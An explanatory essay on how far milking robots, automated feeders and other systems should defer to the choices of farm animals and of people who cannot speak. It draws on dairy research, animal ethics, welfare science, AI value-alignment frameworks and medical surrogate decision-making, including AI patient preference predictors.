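# Should automated systems defer to the choices of animals and others who cannot speak?

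## How milking robots and automated feeders respond to animals' choices

An automatic milking system is a robot that milks dairy cows without a person present. Automated feeders dispense milk to calves, or concentrate (a dense, energy-rich feed that cattle like) to older animals, one individual at a time. The software in these machines responds to whether an animal walks in or stays away, and whether she eats or leaves. She had no say in whether the machine was installed, she cannot tell anyone what she thinks of it, and people designed every option she has. How much authority her choices should still have over the machine is a question for animal ethics, and partly for the ethics of caring for people who cannot speak for themselves.

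### One visit to the robot

A cow walks to the milking box, usually because there is concentrated feed in it. A reader picks up the tag on her collar, and the robot's control software looks up her record, mainly to check how long ago she was last milked. If enough hours have passed, a robotic arm cleans her teats and attaches the cups, and she eats her portion of feed while the milk flows. Then the cups come off, the exit opens and she leaves. If too few hours have passed, the exit opens straight away and she leaves without being milked or fed. *Dairy farming technologies and the agency of cows* (Kramer and Bovenkerk, 2024) draws on fieldwork on Dutch farms to describe robots that typically carry a probe, which can give a cow an electric shock if she lingers too long after milking.

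The minimum milking interval is the number of hours that must pass before a cow can be milked again, and a visit that comes too early is called a refused visit. Refusals are common in some herds. Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne (2022), in *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows*, set the interval at either four or six hours for grazing cows, and about one visit in three ended in refusal. One reason for the interval is that a robot can do about 150 to 180 milkings a day, and a cow who came back every hour for the feed would use up slots that other cows need.

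The interval can differ from cow to cow. In the Swedish herd studied in *Full-lactation performance of multiparous dairy cows with differing residual feed intake*, it was six hours for most cows but four for those with a high cell count in their milk, a sign of udder inflammation. *Temporal Distribution of Milking Events in a Dairy Herd* (Szambelan, Busanello and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller set of rules, from a Brazilian farm with two robots and about a hundred cows. A cow there gets permission once a set number of hours has passed since her last milking, or sooner if the controller predicts that she will give more than a set weight of milk.

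| Stage of lactation | Permission, cow with her first calf | Permission, older cow | Late if still unmilked this long after permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 110 days | 5 h, or over 8 kg expected | 6.5 h, or over 8 kg expected | 8.5 h |
| From day 111 | 6.5 h, or over 9 kg expected | 7 h, or over 10 kg expected | 9.5 h |
| Last 90 days before calving | 9.5 h, or over 10 kg expected | 10 h, or over 10 kg expected | 12 h |

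The last column deals with cows who don't come. The system puts a red flag on late cows, and on this farm people went round at five in the morning, one in the afternoon and six in the evening to drive them to the robot. Cows who need this are called fetch cows, and according to Szambelan and colleagues, they tend to be lame or otherwise unwell, or near the start or end of lactation. The farm can therefore overrule a cow's choice either by refusing her visit or by fetching her when she hasn't come.

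How much choice a cow has also depends on the barn's layout. In free traffic, she can reach feed, water and a place to lie down without going near the robot, and she may ignore it. Guided traffic adds gates that steer her towards the robot. In forced traffic, she must pass the robot to get to feed or rest. Szambelan and colleagues call the Brazilian layout guided, but its selection gate is the only way into the feeding area, and the gate sends any cow with milking permission to the robots' waiting area instead. A hungry cow who is due for milking can't go straight to the feed, so this layout is hard to distinguish from forced traffic. The barn in *Behavioral Indicators of Heat Stress in Dairy Cows Under Subtropical Conditions* had the same milk-first pattern, with no feed in the robot to attract cows.

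The two major advantages of milking robots are less work and more milk per cow, according to *Unlocking insights* (Gislon, Bava and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on robotic milking. Giving cows a choice was not the main selling point. The review dates the first robot on a commercial farm to 1992, in the Netherlands, and puts the number now working worldwide at around 50,000. *Dertig jaar melkrobot* (Feenstra, 2022), a Dutch trade-magazine history, puts it at about 80,000, up from 800 in 2000. The 80,000 figure is an estimate by the two largest makers, so the review's number is probably safer, though neither is a census. National counts are firmer. In 2023, 18% of barns in Canada's milk-recording programme had robots (1,137 with, 5,096 without), according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Dairy barns by type in Canada* (2024). About one in three Dutch dairy farms had them that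 year, according to Melkvee's *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie* (2024).

### When an animal comes back for more feed

A concentrate dispenser also reads the cow's tag, but it controls how much concentrate she gets. Kramer and Bovenkerk describe how the software infers a cow's needs from how long she has been in milk, how much milk she gives and how much concentrate she has been eating, among other things. The software then sets a daily allowance, which the dispenser has to spread over the day because a large amount of concentrate at once can upset the rumen.

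*Effect of the Meal Interval Setting of an Automated Concentrate Feeding System* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a feeder for beef steers. The controller divides the day into four or six equal intervals and splits the feed allowance equally among them. When a steer enters, a gate shuts behind him and the feed drops in portions of 80 to 90 grams, so a two-kilogram share takes up to 25 drops. Any feed he doesn't claim carries over to the next interval. Once he has used up his share, the gate reopens, and he gets nothing if he returns before the next interval.

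The system logs the time the steer came in on that wasted trip, records a ten-minute stay however long he was actually there, and discards any further entries he makes within those ten minutes. Three attempts in quick succession therefore leave the same record as one. The researchers had to film the animals to find out how long they really spent in the feeder.

Calves on automated milk feeders face a similar limit. *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors* (Carslake, Occhiuto and colleagues, 2022) used a feeder at a research farm in Nottingham that recognises a calf by its ear tag, mixes milk powder with warm water and offers up to two litres. A calf that drinks it all must wait two hours for its next allowance. If it drinks only part, the rest stays available until the two hours are up. The feeder also sets a daily maximum, which rises with age at first and was ten litres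 for every calf during the study. After 35 days in the group pen, the maximum drops by 400 millilitres a day, whatever the calf does, and reaches zero 25 days later.

On average, the calves visited the feeder about ten times a day, counting closely spaced visits as one, and drank almost two litres per milk meal. Because each calf was limited to ten litres a day, only about five of those visits could have ended in milk. Researchers call the others unrewarded visits. This feeder logs them, along with whether the calf was entitled to milk at the time.

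This rationing isn't technically necessary. A person chooses the setting that determines whether a calf gets more milk when it returns to the teat. In *Response to ad libitum milk allowance by crossbred dairy and dairy–beef calves*, the same automated feeder gave 47 calves eight litres a day and let 44 others in the same pens drink as much as they liked, until weaning at 56 days. The feeding station in *A comparison of indoor and outdoor calf housing systems* split each calf's milk into four feeds, with a four-hour wait after each, but gave concentrate freely, 200 grams at a time.

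### What counts as a choice, and whose

A revealed choice is what an individual does when several options are open, taken as a sign of what that individual prefers. Economists, for example, infer people's preferences from their purchases. The inference can be wrong even when the behaviour is recorded correctly. A cow may walk into a milking robot because she wants the concentrate, because her udder is uncomfortably full, or because the robot stands between her and the feed trough. Cho and colleagues suspect that concentrate attracts cows more strongly than relief from a full udder does.

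How much an observer can infer from a choice depends on the options open to the animal and the drawbacks and rewards of each. In a free-traffic barn, a resting cow has roughly three options: stay put, eat at the trough, or go to the robot for concentrate and a milking. In the Brazilian barn, once she is due for milking, she cannot eat at the trough without first going to the robots' waiting area. She may take the same walk at the same hour in both barns, but in the Brazilian barn an observer can infer less from it about what she thinks of milking. Other cows also affect her options. Kramer and Bovenkerk often saw cows chase one another away from concentrate boxes, so a low-ranking animal can face a fight when she tries to eat.

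Here, those who "cannot speak" are animals, infants, and people with advanced dementia or profound intellectual disability. An infant will normally learn to say what it thinks, and a person with dementia once could and may have left wishes behind, but a cow will never be able to say what it thinks. All of them can move towards a thing or pull away from it, though none can give informed consent. Farm animals are the main case because they are the group whose movements already operate machines in large numbers.

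### Recording a choice, predicting from it, deferring to it

A machine can do three things with an animal's choice, and these are easily confused in a sales brochure. It can record the choice, use it to predict something, such as what the animal will do next or whether it is falling ill, or defer to it. Deferring means letting the choice determine what the system does, even when the system's own estimate of what is best differs.

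Nearly all of these machines keep records, but the records have gaps. The Brazilian robots logged 94,611 milkings in a year, but Szambelan and colleagues could not tell from the data which cows had come voluntarily and which had been fetched. Refusals were stored in each cow's individual file, where they were hard to combine into one dataset. The events in which a cow's choice conflicted with the system's response are therefore the hardest to recover from the logs, which makes it difficult to measure how often they happen.

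Predicting illness is less settled. *Early detection of bovine respiratory disease in pre-weaned dairy calves* (Bushby, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to identify respiratory disease in 172 calves from their movement, social contact and milk-feeder visits, including visits when they were not entitled to milk. The best version caught about 62% of the sick cases and raised a false alarm on about 13% of the healthy ones. The distance a calf walked in a day contributed most to the predictions, and the feeding data added little. Commercial systems are also moving toward prediction. A sales manager at Lely, the largest maker of milking robots, told Feenstra that the company's software had gone from sending alerts to making diagnoses, and that forecasts would come next.

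A prediction of this kind may well help the animal, but it gives the animal no say. *Performance and Behavioural Responses of Group Housed Dairy Calves* discusses unrewarded visits to the feeder as a possible indicator of hunger. In week five of the experiment in *Characteristics of the Oxidative Status in Dairy Calves*, calves on restricted milk went to the feeder 26.5 times a day on average, against 16.4 for calves on a generous allowance. A feeder like the one in Nottingham therefore already records some evidence that a calf wants more milk. A farmer may read that evidence, or a model may use it to look for disease, but the milk programme does not change in response.

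Some farm machines defer to animals' choices in some respects. The plainest case is probably the rotating brush, which starts when a cow leans on it. Kramer and Bovenkerk describe models that she can swing around to reach the parts she wants, and no one sets how much brushing she gets. The calf feeder with no milk limit lets calves decide how much to drink until the day of weaning. The milking robot lets a cow decide when to be milked, but only within a set window. For an older cow in mid-lactation on the Brazilian farm, permission starts seven hours after her last milking at the latest, and the red flag goes up nine and a half hours after that. In between, the robot milks her if she turns up and otherwise waits. The system disregards her choice if she comes before the window opens or stays away after it closes.

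Lely's sales manager also told Feenstra that the cow decides for herself when she eats, drinks, lies down or is milked. This is true of milking only within the window, and it is mostly untrue of concentrate. Robotic milking can also be done without a window. Feenstra reports that two makers now sell "batch milking", in which robots milk the whole herd at fixed times, as in an ordinary parlour.

None of the machines described above defers in the full sense, which means following the animal's choice when it conflicts with the system's estimate. A brush makes no estimate, and neither, really, does a calf feeder with its limit switched off. The milking robot comes closer, because it waits for a cow who is due and hasn't come, even though the farm would generally like more milkings than it gets. The conflict is clearer when a machine refuses a visit, and there it always follows the controller's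 rule over the animal's choice. A feeder would be deferring in the full sense if it worked out a ration of eight litres, then poured a ninth because the calf came back for it.

An animal, or a person who cannot speak, may choose something other than what the system estimates to be best. How far should the system defer to that choice, given that the chooser never consented to the arrangement and did not help decide which options were offered?

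There are three main views. The first is that the individual's own choice should normally decide, and anyone who wants to override it needs a good reason. The second is that a choice is evidence about welfare, often good evidence, which a guardian such as a farmer, vet or carer should weigh with everything else they know. The third is that accepting something is not the same as consenting to it, so a cow who walks into a milking robot has not authorised what it does to her, even if its makers call the system "voluntary".

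## The view that the animal's own choice should normally decide

Suppose software controls the gate between a barn and a pasture. A cow walks up to the gate on a cold, wet afternoon, and the software predicts from the weather and her health records that she would be better off indoors. On this view, the software should open the gate anyway. People decide beforehand which options could do her serious harm, and the software never offers those. Among the remaining options, it follows her choice, even when an expert model predicts that another would be better for her.

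This gives her choice authority, which is stronger than giving it some weight. If her choice were only one consideration among others, the controller would override it whenever the predicted benefit was large enough. Pepper and Healey explain in *Interspecies Justice* that an individual's will has authority in some area of life when it rules out other people's appeals to that individual's own good. Their example is a patient who refuses life-saving surgery. The surgeon may be right about the years of life the patient is giving up, but those years no longer count as a reason to operate.

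Pepper and Healey set two conditions for this authority. The individual must have an interest in running her own life in a given area that is strong enough to put duties on others, and she must be competent in that area. They judge competence one area at a time, as doctors do. A patient may be competent to accept a mild sedative but not to decide on a complicated course of treatment. A cow might likewise be competent to choose where she lies down but not to decide whether she needs a vaccine.

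Three separate arguments support the view, and they don't justify the same amount of deference.

### Respect for the animal's will

Animals act from a will of their own and have an interest in shaping their lives, so overriding them may wrong them even when it does them no harm. Many philosophers have doubted that animals act in the full sense, because they thought action required reasoning about what one ought to do. In reply, Sebo (2013), in *Can Animals Share Agency?*, distinguishes two kinds of agency. Propositional agency, which Sebo thinks only humans have, is acting on a judgement about what one has reason to do. Perceptual agency is acting on an experience of something as a thing to pursue or avoid. A person can eat a sandwich because she has concluded that she should, or because it simply strikes her as something to eat. Sebo's dog, Smoky, eats only because food strikes him that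 way, never because he thinks he should.

Perceptual agents can still work out how to get what they want. Kramer and Bovenkerk, drawing on Sebo's account, give the example of an animal that wants an apple and uses mental images to consider how to get it. They also explain why this kind of agency matters morally when the agency of objects does not, using a distinction from Meijer and Bovenkerk's *Taking animal perspectives into account in animal ethics*. An animal acts out of a will or desire. A gate has neither, though some social theorists call it an agent because it changes what cows do.

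A cow in a barn can do little of what she wants unless people cooperate. The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have done the most to work out the implications. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka mentions "dependent agency" as one of several models that people have developed for humans who can't represent themselves, such as young children and people with cognitive disabilities. A dependent agent has her own wishes but needs other people to notice and interpret them and help her act on them.

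Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, find this idea in the United Nations conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities. As they read the conventions, even very young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities have a right to help shape the rules they live by, as well as rights to protection and care. Many of these people can't state a view, so honouring that right means paying attention to their gestures, expressions and sounds. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that domesticated animals are owed the same, because humans brought them into society and bred them to depend on human care.

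Dependence affects what a machine should do. A right against interference would be enough reason to open the pasture gate, but it wouldn't obviously entitle a calf to more milk than its ration, because pouring milk is a service. Dependent agency covers the milk too, because the calf lives in a pen and can't get milk anywhere else, so its choices have no effect unless someone supplies what it chooses.

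### What the animal knows about itself

A cow can feel whether her udder is tight and whether the concrete hurts her feet. The milking robot's software has the time since her last milking and a predicted yield. Pepper and Healey argue that animals are often better placed than people to know whether an activity is enjoyable, interesting or soothing for them, so following their choices will often serve their other interests too.

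The argument from knowledge supports deference only while the animal is better informed than the system about her own welfare. A cow may know that concentrate tastes good without knowing that too much of it can harm her rumen by evening. If a model came to predict her welfare more accurately than her own choices did, the argument would support following the model instead.

There is still a case for a firm rule. Pepper and Healey point out that animals find it frustrating to be overridden and enjoy getting what they want by their own efforts. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, also link self-directed behaviour to pleasant experiences. If so, each override reduces the animal's welfare somewhat, even when the model is right. Suppose the model and the animal disagree ten times, the model is right six times, and each right or wrong decision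 adds or removes one unit of welfare. Overriding the animal every time gains six units and loses four, for a net gain of two. But if each override also causes a quarter of a unit of frustration, the total frustration is two and a half units, and deferring would have been better. If the model is right nine times, the net gain before frustration is eight units, and overriding is clearly better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how deferring can be better even when the animal is wrong more often than the model, and how the argument fails if the model is accurate enough.

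### Getting what one chooses as part of a good life

It may also be good for an individual to get what she prefers, simply because she prefers it. On one theory of welfare, the preferences that matter are choice-based preferences, meaning what an individual actually chooses or would choose. If a cow takes hay when silage is also in front of her, she prefers hay on this definition. A behaviour counts as a choice only if it is under voluntary control and driven by something the animal is conscious of, such as a feeling or an intention. This excludes reflexes, such as jerking a foot off a sharp stone, but may include walking round a stony track.

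Which animals have such preferences depends on how we define them. If voluntary control guided by conscious feelings is enough, cows, pigs and hens very probably qualify. There is good evidence that mammals and birds in general can hold information in mind and direct their own attention, and patchier evidence for fish. If the animal must also be conscious of a plan, far fewer qualify. The best evidence of planning comes from apes and the crow family, which farms don't keep. Hens have shown some ability to wait for a better reward, but they may not need a plan to do that.

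This is hard to defend as a theory of welfare. The philosopher Chris Heathwood calls such preferences behavioural desires and argues that satisfying them has no value in itself, because someone can choose a thing without being attracted to it. When a hungry cow in the Brazilian barn walked into the robots' waiting area on her way to the feed, she got what she chose, but it would be odd to say that the gate had improved her life by giving her a preference to satisfy. One could count only the choices that express something she wants or enjoys, but then the wanting or enjoyment is what matters for her welfare, and the choice is only evidence of it.

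Pepper and Healey offer a more promising version of this idea, that controlling its own life can be part of a good life for an animal, apart from the effects of that control, much as people care about choosing their own work and friends. Their version avoids the problem of the Brazilian barn, because a cow with only one route to her food has very little control. It is also close to the argument from respect, which is the main support for this view.

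### Larger choices at a sanctuary

Farm machines respond mostly to small choices, such as when to eat or which brush to lean on. Kramer and Bovenkerk observe that farming leaves animals little freedom to make basic choices about where and with whom they live. In *Animal Agency in Community*, Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox studied what animals do when they have that freedom at VINE, a sanctuary for formerly farmed animals on 100 hilly acres in Vermont. It had more than 600 residents of about 18 species, many of which mixed freely in a large shared area called the Commons.

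Eight researchers spent four days there in April 2018. They put up fences and handed out feed alongside the staff. They also took notes, photographs and videos, and asked the people who lived and worked there about individual animals. They had no hypothesis to test. Afterwards they pooled their notes and sorted them by theme, including how animals used space and affected the daily routine.

Many residents had chosen where to live. Two chickens went into the infirmary, recovered and refused to leave, so it became their home. Some ducks took over a coop meant for roosters. Residents also chose their company. A sheep called Shadow spent the days with the alpacas instead of the other sheep, and two emus that wanted to be alone got their own territory. A gate separated the Commons from the upper pasture, where a half-wild herd of cows lived. Many cows could go through by standing at the gate until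 someone opened it. Some did this often and others never did. People kept a few cows out of the Commons because they were too large or boisterous to be safe there.

In one case, staff deferred in the full sense. They usually encouraged frail cows to live in the Commons because the upper pasture is rugged, but when one cow in poor health repeatedly showed that she wanted to be with the upper herd, they let her go. Staff also accepted extra work to respect the animals' choices. One carer spent hours counting cows over a large range when a smaller one would have been easier to check.

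On other matters staff overrode the animals. A rooster called Baldy tried hard to stay out of the coop at night, but staff shut him in because he didn't know how to avoid predators. They gave medical treatment to animals that resisted it, and they sterilised some males as a last resort when repeated mounting endangered others. Where they could, they changed a procedure the animals disliked instead of dropping it. Birds disliked being caught in the open for their daily health check, so staff began to handle them as they came out of the coop in the morning.

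This is good evidence that people can offer farm animals larger choices and interpret their responses, but weak evidence that the animals are better off for it. Four days is a short time, much of the detail came from staff who believed in the project, and two of the authors had given the sanctuary modest donations. Blattner and colleagues also warn that earlier deprivation may have shaped what the residents want. They don't compare how animals fared when people did and didn't follow their choices, so although the frail cow's move shows that people respected her will, it doesn't show that she chose well.

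### Whether unreflective choices can have authority

One objection is that human choices have authority because people can reflect on them. Someone who refuses surgery can ask whether fear is distorting her judgement and whether refusing fits her other values. As far as anyone knows, a cow at a gate can't question her wish to go through it in this way. Her wish may therefore deserve consideration even if no one is obliged to follow it.

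Sebo concedes much of this. He holds that perceptual agency is enough for rights to life, liberty and property, but not for a right to autonomy, by which he means a right to make informed decisions or give informed consent. He assumes these conclusions in that paper, having argued for them elsewhere, but they matter here because defenders of animal agency often rely on his account. That account establishes that a cow acts, but not that her choice should override a better-informed estimate of her good.

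Pepper and Healey reply that much of what autonomy protects in humans is ordinary. People want to decide for themselves whether to be cuddled, what to have for dinner and whether to go for a run, and they seldom reflect much on these choices. Pepper and Healey describe Esther, a 650-pound house pig who spends her mornings rooting in the garden and playing with her toys. They argue that she has a similar interest in deciding when to eat, when to play and whether anyone grooms her. Long-term planning and self-examination may be necessary for the full value of autonomy, but an individual can have an interest in controlling what happens to her without either.

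Kymlicka and Donaldson add that a test of rational reflection would exclude many humans. They are writing about who counts as a citizen, but the point also applies to whose choices should decide. Young children and people with dementia would fail the test, and everyone else would pass it for only part of their lives.

A critic could answer that we respect an adult's unreflective choice of dinner because she could reflect on it. That doesn't explain why it seems wrong to force a disliked meal on someone with a profound intellectual disability when another meal is available. Her dislike seems to be reason enough, and nobody asks whether she has reflected on it. The comparison with people's unreflective choices therefore works well for everyday matters, but less well for decisions with large or distant consequences, where carers do override people who can't understand what is at stake. Most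 of the choices a farm machine controls, such as access to a brush or a pasture, are everyday ones.

### Who screens the menu

Somebody has to decide which options are too harmful to offer. On a farm it would probably be the farmer, with advice from a vet and default settings from the manufacturer. They would have to estimate what is good for the animal, and the view was supposed to stop such estimates from overruling the animal's choice. Screening the options therefore brings back paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good. An essay in Animal Liberation Currents calls it patronising for humans to remain the group that decides what is best for animals, and that objection still applies when humans screen the options.

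How much paternalism comes back depends on what counts as serious harm. If every option below the best one counts as harmful, only one option remains and the animal has no choice. Even ruling out only the most harmful options is stricter than anything most people would accept for themselves. Pepper and Healey hold that a competent adult may take up BASE jumping, and that others would wrong her by preventing it.

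Their condition of competence suggests that the screen could remove only the options whose dangers the animal can't perceive or learn about, and leave those whose drawbacks she can feel. Baldy didn't understand what might come for him at night, so shutting him in was defensible. The cow at the pasture gate knows what cold rain is like, and if she goes out and dislikes it she can come back, provided the gate opens for her. The screen would remove unlimited concentrate because the harm comes hours after the pleasure. The frail cow at VINE is a harder case, since she could presumably feel that the hills were tiring but may not have foreseen a bad fall.

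A screen for serious harm, which lets people remove options that would hurt an animal, is sensible but can be abused. Kymlicka and Donaldson describe Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. Lou injured his leg, and Bill refused to work with another ox. The college decided to slaughter both and serve them in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college declined, partly because retired oxen would go on using resources. It also claimed that the move would be so stressful that the oxen were better off dead. This claim took the form of a screen for serious harm, but Kymlicka and Donaldson reasonably dismiss it as bad faith. They take Bill's refusal as a wish to retire with Lou, which is a generous reading, since he may only have disliked working beside a stranger.

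Some limits on farms serve purposes other than protecting an animal from its own choice. For example, keeping a milking robot free for other cows may be a good reason to refuse a cow's visit.

Screening also doesn't add options that nobody thought to include. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2016), in *Linking animal ethics and animal welfare science*, complain that welfare scientists generally take animal farming for granted and look for improvements within it. They want research to start from what relations, if any, domesticated animals want with people. A controller that obeyed a cow's choice between two brands of concentrate would technically let the animal decide, but it wouldn't address that question. VINE went somewhat further by adding options in response to what residents did. When staff discovered that a duck who avoided the big pond liked swimming in a children's paddling pool, they let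 him use the pool.

Blattner and colleagues accept that their account of agency is incomplete without a theory of when paternalism is just. That theory would have to cover who screens the animal's options as well as which ones they may remove. The staff who shut Baldy in at night had no product to sell, but the person who sets the limits on a dairy farm usually sells the milk and so has a financial interest in what the cows are allowed to choose. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs somebody else to set those limits, or at least check them.

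## The view that choice is evidence of welfare, to be weighed by a guardian

On this view, what matters is how the cow's life goes for her. Her choice is evidence about that, alongside her health, her physiology and signs of what she feels. When she comes to the pasture gate, the software treats her wish to go out as a reason to open it, because cows often know what is good for them. But it also has her temperature, her health records and a weather forecast, and if all of this together suggests that she will be worse off outside, it keeps her in. The software acts as her guardian, which here means any person or machine that decides for an individual and is supposed to aim at that individual's good.

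### Health, and what the animal wants

Scientists measure animal welfare in many ways, and the results often conflict. Dawkins, a biologist at Oxford, argues in *Using behaviour to assess animal welfare* (2004) that every measure should help show either whether the animal is healthy or whether it has what it wants, and that a longer checklist won't help.

Dawkins's example is an experiment in which pairs of laying hens spent five days in a box with two compartments. One always held food, water and a nest box. The other had a bare wire floor for some pairs, and wood shavings and sprouting wheat for the rest. Hens given shavings and wheat spent more time in the second compartment than hens given bare wire did, which suggests that they liked it. They also had more stress hormone in their droppings, and their eggshells thinned more. A checklist that weighted these three measures equally would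 favour bare wire by two to one. Dawkins sides with the hens' preference and takes the other two results as signs that these hens were more excited.

She is probably right about the hormone, which also rises when animals eat or mate. The eggshells are less clear, because thinner shells could reflect physical harm, which would count under health, and five days is a short time to find out whether they do.

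In this method, researchers use choice to interpret the other measures. In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021), Dawkins points out that cows' eye temperature fell both when they were confined in a metal crush for foot trimming and when they got especially tasty food. A controller that measured only eye temperature couldn't distinguish the two situations. She proposes starting with choice tests, which show what animals want and what they avoid. Researchers then watch the animals in both kinds of situation and look for sounds, movements or hormone patterns that occur in only one of them. A computer on a farm can monitor those signs. Chicks, for instance, give loud, high-pitched calls when they are cold, hungry or alone, and soft twitters when they are warm and in company. Pigs' grunts were less useful when she wrote, because the grunts from good and bad situations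 overlapped too much.

Animals' choices therefore have a lot of influence here, mostly over how researchers interpret the measures. Once researchers have learned from past choices what discomfort looks like, a controller can use signs of discomfort to overrule an individual cow's current choice.

Dawkins's two questions can also have different answers. A steer may want more concentrate than his rumen can safely digest. Dawkins calls health the foundation of good welfare, which suggests that avoiding serious illness should come before giving an animal what it wants. But when something an animal badly wants would cause only minor ill health, a guardian still has to judge whether it is worth it to the animal.

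### Choosing as a source of good feelings

Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*, hold that an animal's welfare consists entirely of how it feels. On their view, choosing is valuable only for the feelings it produces. The animal can enjoy what it gets by choosing, or enjoy having control.

Their evidence for the enjoyment of control includes experiments in which monkeys and rodents could switch the light in their enclosure on and off. The animals pressed the switch whether the light was on or off, so they apparently weren't seeking light or darkness. Maned wolves spent a long time searching for scattered food even when there was food on a tray. Browning and Veit concede that boredom or instinct might explain some of this behavior, but they doubt that either explains all of it.

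They also see a practical reason to offer choices, because a guardian may guess wrong about what an animal likes. When saki monkeys could turn on recordings by entering a tube, they sometimes chose sounds that the researchers hadn't expected them to like, including traffic. A guardian choosing the sounds for them would probably have left traffic out. Browning and Veit therefore want carers to provide choice wherever practical, but to limit it when an animal's welfare is at risk, for example when the animal would overeat unhealthy food.

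They say milking robots add to cows' agency because a cow can choose when to be milked. This is fair compared with a parlour where people bring in the herd at fixed times, at least for the hours between permission and fetching. But the robot fits poorly with two of their other views. They want technology of this kind to be primarily for the animals, whereas farms buy milking robots mainly to save labour and get more milk. They also think it would be bad if animals had to perform a task to get food, though they see no problem so long as the animals can get food another way. A free-traffic barn meets that condition for the feed at the trough, but the Brazilian barn, with its milk-first gate, did not.

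A recent proposal would write choice into the guidance that carers use. The Five Domains Model is a framework for assessing how animals experience their lives, and at least 56 organisations and companies have adopted it. The Five Provisions are a companion list of what carers should provide. Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor (2026), in *Updating the Five Provisions*, propose renaming the fourth provision, "Appropriate Behaviour", as "Appropriate Choices". They set two conditions for a choice to be appropriate:

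- **Genuine control.** The animal's actions must lead to different results that matter to it.
- **A fitting level of challenge.** The choice must be hard enough to engage the animal, but not so hard that it causes frustration.

The condition of control is a useful test of farm machines. The rotating brush easily meets it. The Nottingham milk feeder meets it only partly, because the calves had some control over when they drank but none over how much once they were drinking their full ration.

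Littlewood and her co-authors treat giving animals choices as a means and judge its success by what the animals experience, so a farm couldn't claim good welfare just by listing the options in its barn. They cite a review in which most experiments found better welfare when animals could choose, though the experiments were few and covered a narrow range of species. Their conditions don't cover when a carer may withdraw an option because the animal keeps choosing it.

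### What an AI system could aim at

A software controller needs a more definite aim than "the animal's good". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow when it acts for a person. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (Ziesche, 2021) applies three of them to animals.

| The AI follows | What it does for a person | Ziesche's counterpart for animals |
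|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Carries out the literal command | None |
| Expressed intentions | Does what the person meant | Animals' own reports, if AI ever makes these possible |
| Revealed preferences | Does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Behavioural indicators, such as movements and activities |
| Informed preferences | Does what the person would want if rational and well informed | None |
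| Interests or wellbeing | Does what is objectively best for the person | Functional indicators, such as signs of pain or stress |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as the person or society sees it | None |

On this view, a guardian should serve the interests of those in its care and treat their revealed preferences as evidence of those interests. Gabriel's reasons for distrusting revealed preferences support this approach. People sometimes choose things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they ought to have. Both problems could affect a cow. Gabriel adds that revealed preferences are hard to identify, because many goals would explain the same behaviour.

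But Gabriel doesn't think interests are enough either. Stealing might be in someone's interest even if they aren't entitled to do it, and we can't tell from a list of interests whose should give way when they conflict. He prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can leave people free to direct the system within fixed limits. One such principle would be to follow an animal's choice unless it would lead to serious harm, so a designer could accept Gabriel's argument without accepting the guardian view.

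Ziesche is more confident about machines as guardians. He argues that AI systems would look after animals better than humans do, because humans want animals' meat, milk and habitats and don't know enough about their welfare. He proposes giving AI systems all the available data on animals' bodies and behaviour. He insists on raw data because the conclusions people draw from it tend to be self-serving, and he expects the AI to find patterns that people have missed.

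This would remove one source of bias, but people have usually shaped the data before any AI reads it. In the study by Cho and colleagues, for example, the steer feeder discarded quick repeat entries, and the Brazilian robots' data didn't show which cows had come voluntarily. An AI system can't find a pattern in events that the equipment never recorded.

Ziesche's indicators are also less separate than they appear in the table. Stress hormones are a functional indicator, but Dawkins's hens show that hormone levels can be high when an animal is experiencing something it likes. A system therefore has to know what animals choose before it can use hormones to measure their wellbeing. Someone also has to tell it what counts as a good result because, as Gabriel argues, we can't determine what ought to be done for individuals just from facts about what they do. If the system were told to look for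 whatever accompanies a high milk yield, it would find that in the same raw data instead.

### How medicine decides for people who can't

Medicine has two main standards for these decisions. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker picks whatever would be best for the patient overall. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. The two can conflict when, for example, a blood transfusion might be the best treatment for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who would certainly have refused it.

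Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, say that substituted judgment is for adults who have lost the capacity to decide, and that it respects the autonomy they used to have. Best interests is for those who have never had that capacity, such as very young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. When someone will never have it, the three think the decision should still give some weight to what that person wants now. Such people are the closest human parallel to the cow, and weighing their wishes in this way is more or less the guardian view.

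Substituted judgment has become a subject for AI research because people are bad at it. Most people never write down their wishes, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that relatives and other surrogates misjudge patients' end-of-life wishes in a third or more of cases. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say in surveys. Critics objected that a prediction based on a patient's age and religion doesn't respect her own reasons, even when it is correct. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised version, in which a large language model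 would learn from the patient's own writing and other records of her values.

The results so far are modest but comparable to those of families. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of information found in medical records, and a third on richer personal data. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, a model now several generations old, also got about 70% of choices right after seeing a sample of answers. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, according to the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference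 Predictor)* page.

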